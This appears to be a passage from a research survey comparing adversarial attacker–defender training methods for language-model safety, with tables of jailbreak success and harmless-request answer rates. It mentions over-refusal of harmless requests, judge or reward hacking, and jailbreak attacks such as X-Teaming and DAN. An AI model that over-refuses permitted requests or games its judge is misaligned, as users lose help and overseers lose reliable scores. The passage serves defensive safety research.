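| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Joint training | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Joint training produced the safer model on three of the four benchmarks and tied on the fourth, though the model did slightly worse on harmless requests. Judge hacking probably doesn't explain the improvement over the original model, because a smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained with a different judge still did well under the usual one. But joint training only reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns, from 76% to 66% on the 14B model.

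The fixed attacks in this comparison came from an existing dataset, not from an attacker trained against a frozen copy of the defender. The result therefore favours fresh attacks over old ones, but doesn't show that the attacker and defender have to learn at the same time.

Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium every reply from the defender would be safe. If any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The guarantee covers only safety as scored by the reward model, and training may never reach equilibrium.

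Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to giving the attacker and defender exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish instead of a helpful answer or a proper refusal. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one deflected. It uses separate models for the two roles, and its judge picks the better of two replies. They expect this comparison to be harder to exploit than a numerical score. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies joint training to agents that use tools and rewards the defender for both safety and usefulness.

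Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their own system, AdvGRPO, with both earlier ones, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
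| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused many more harmless requests than AdvGRPO did. The scores for the two earlier systems come from Paulus and colleagues. At least one is disputable, because Liu and colleagues report that their own 7B model answered 96.0% of the XSTest requests.

AdvGRPO first trains the attacker against a frozen defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped that stage, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely across the three runs. They explain that a defender facing an untrained attacker wins too easily to learn much.
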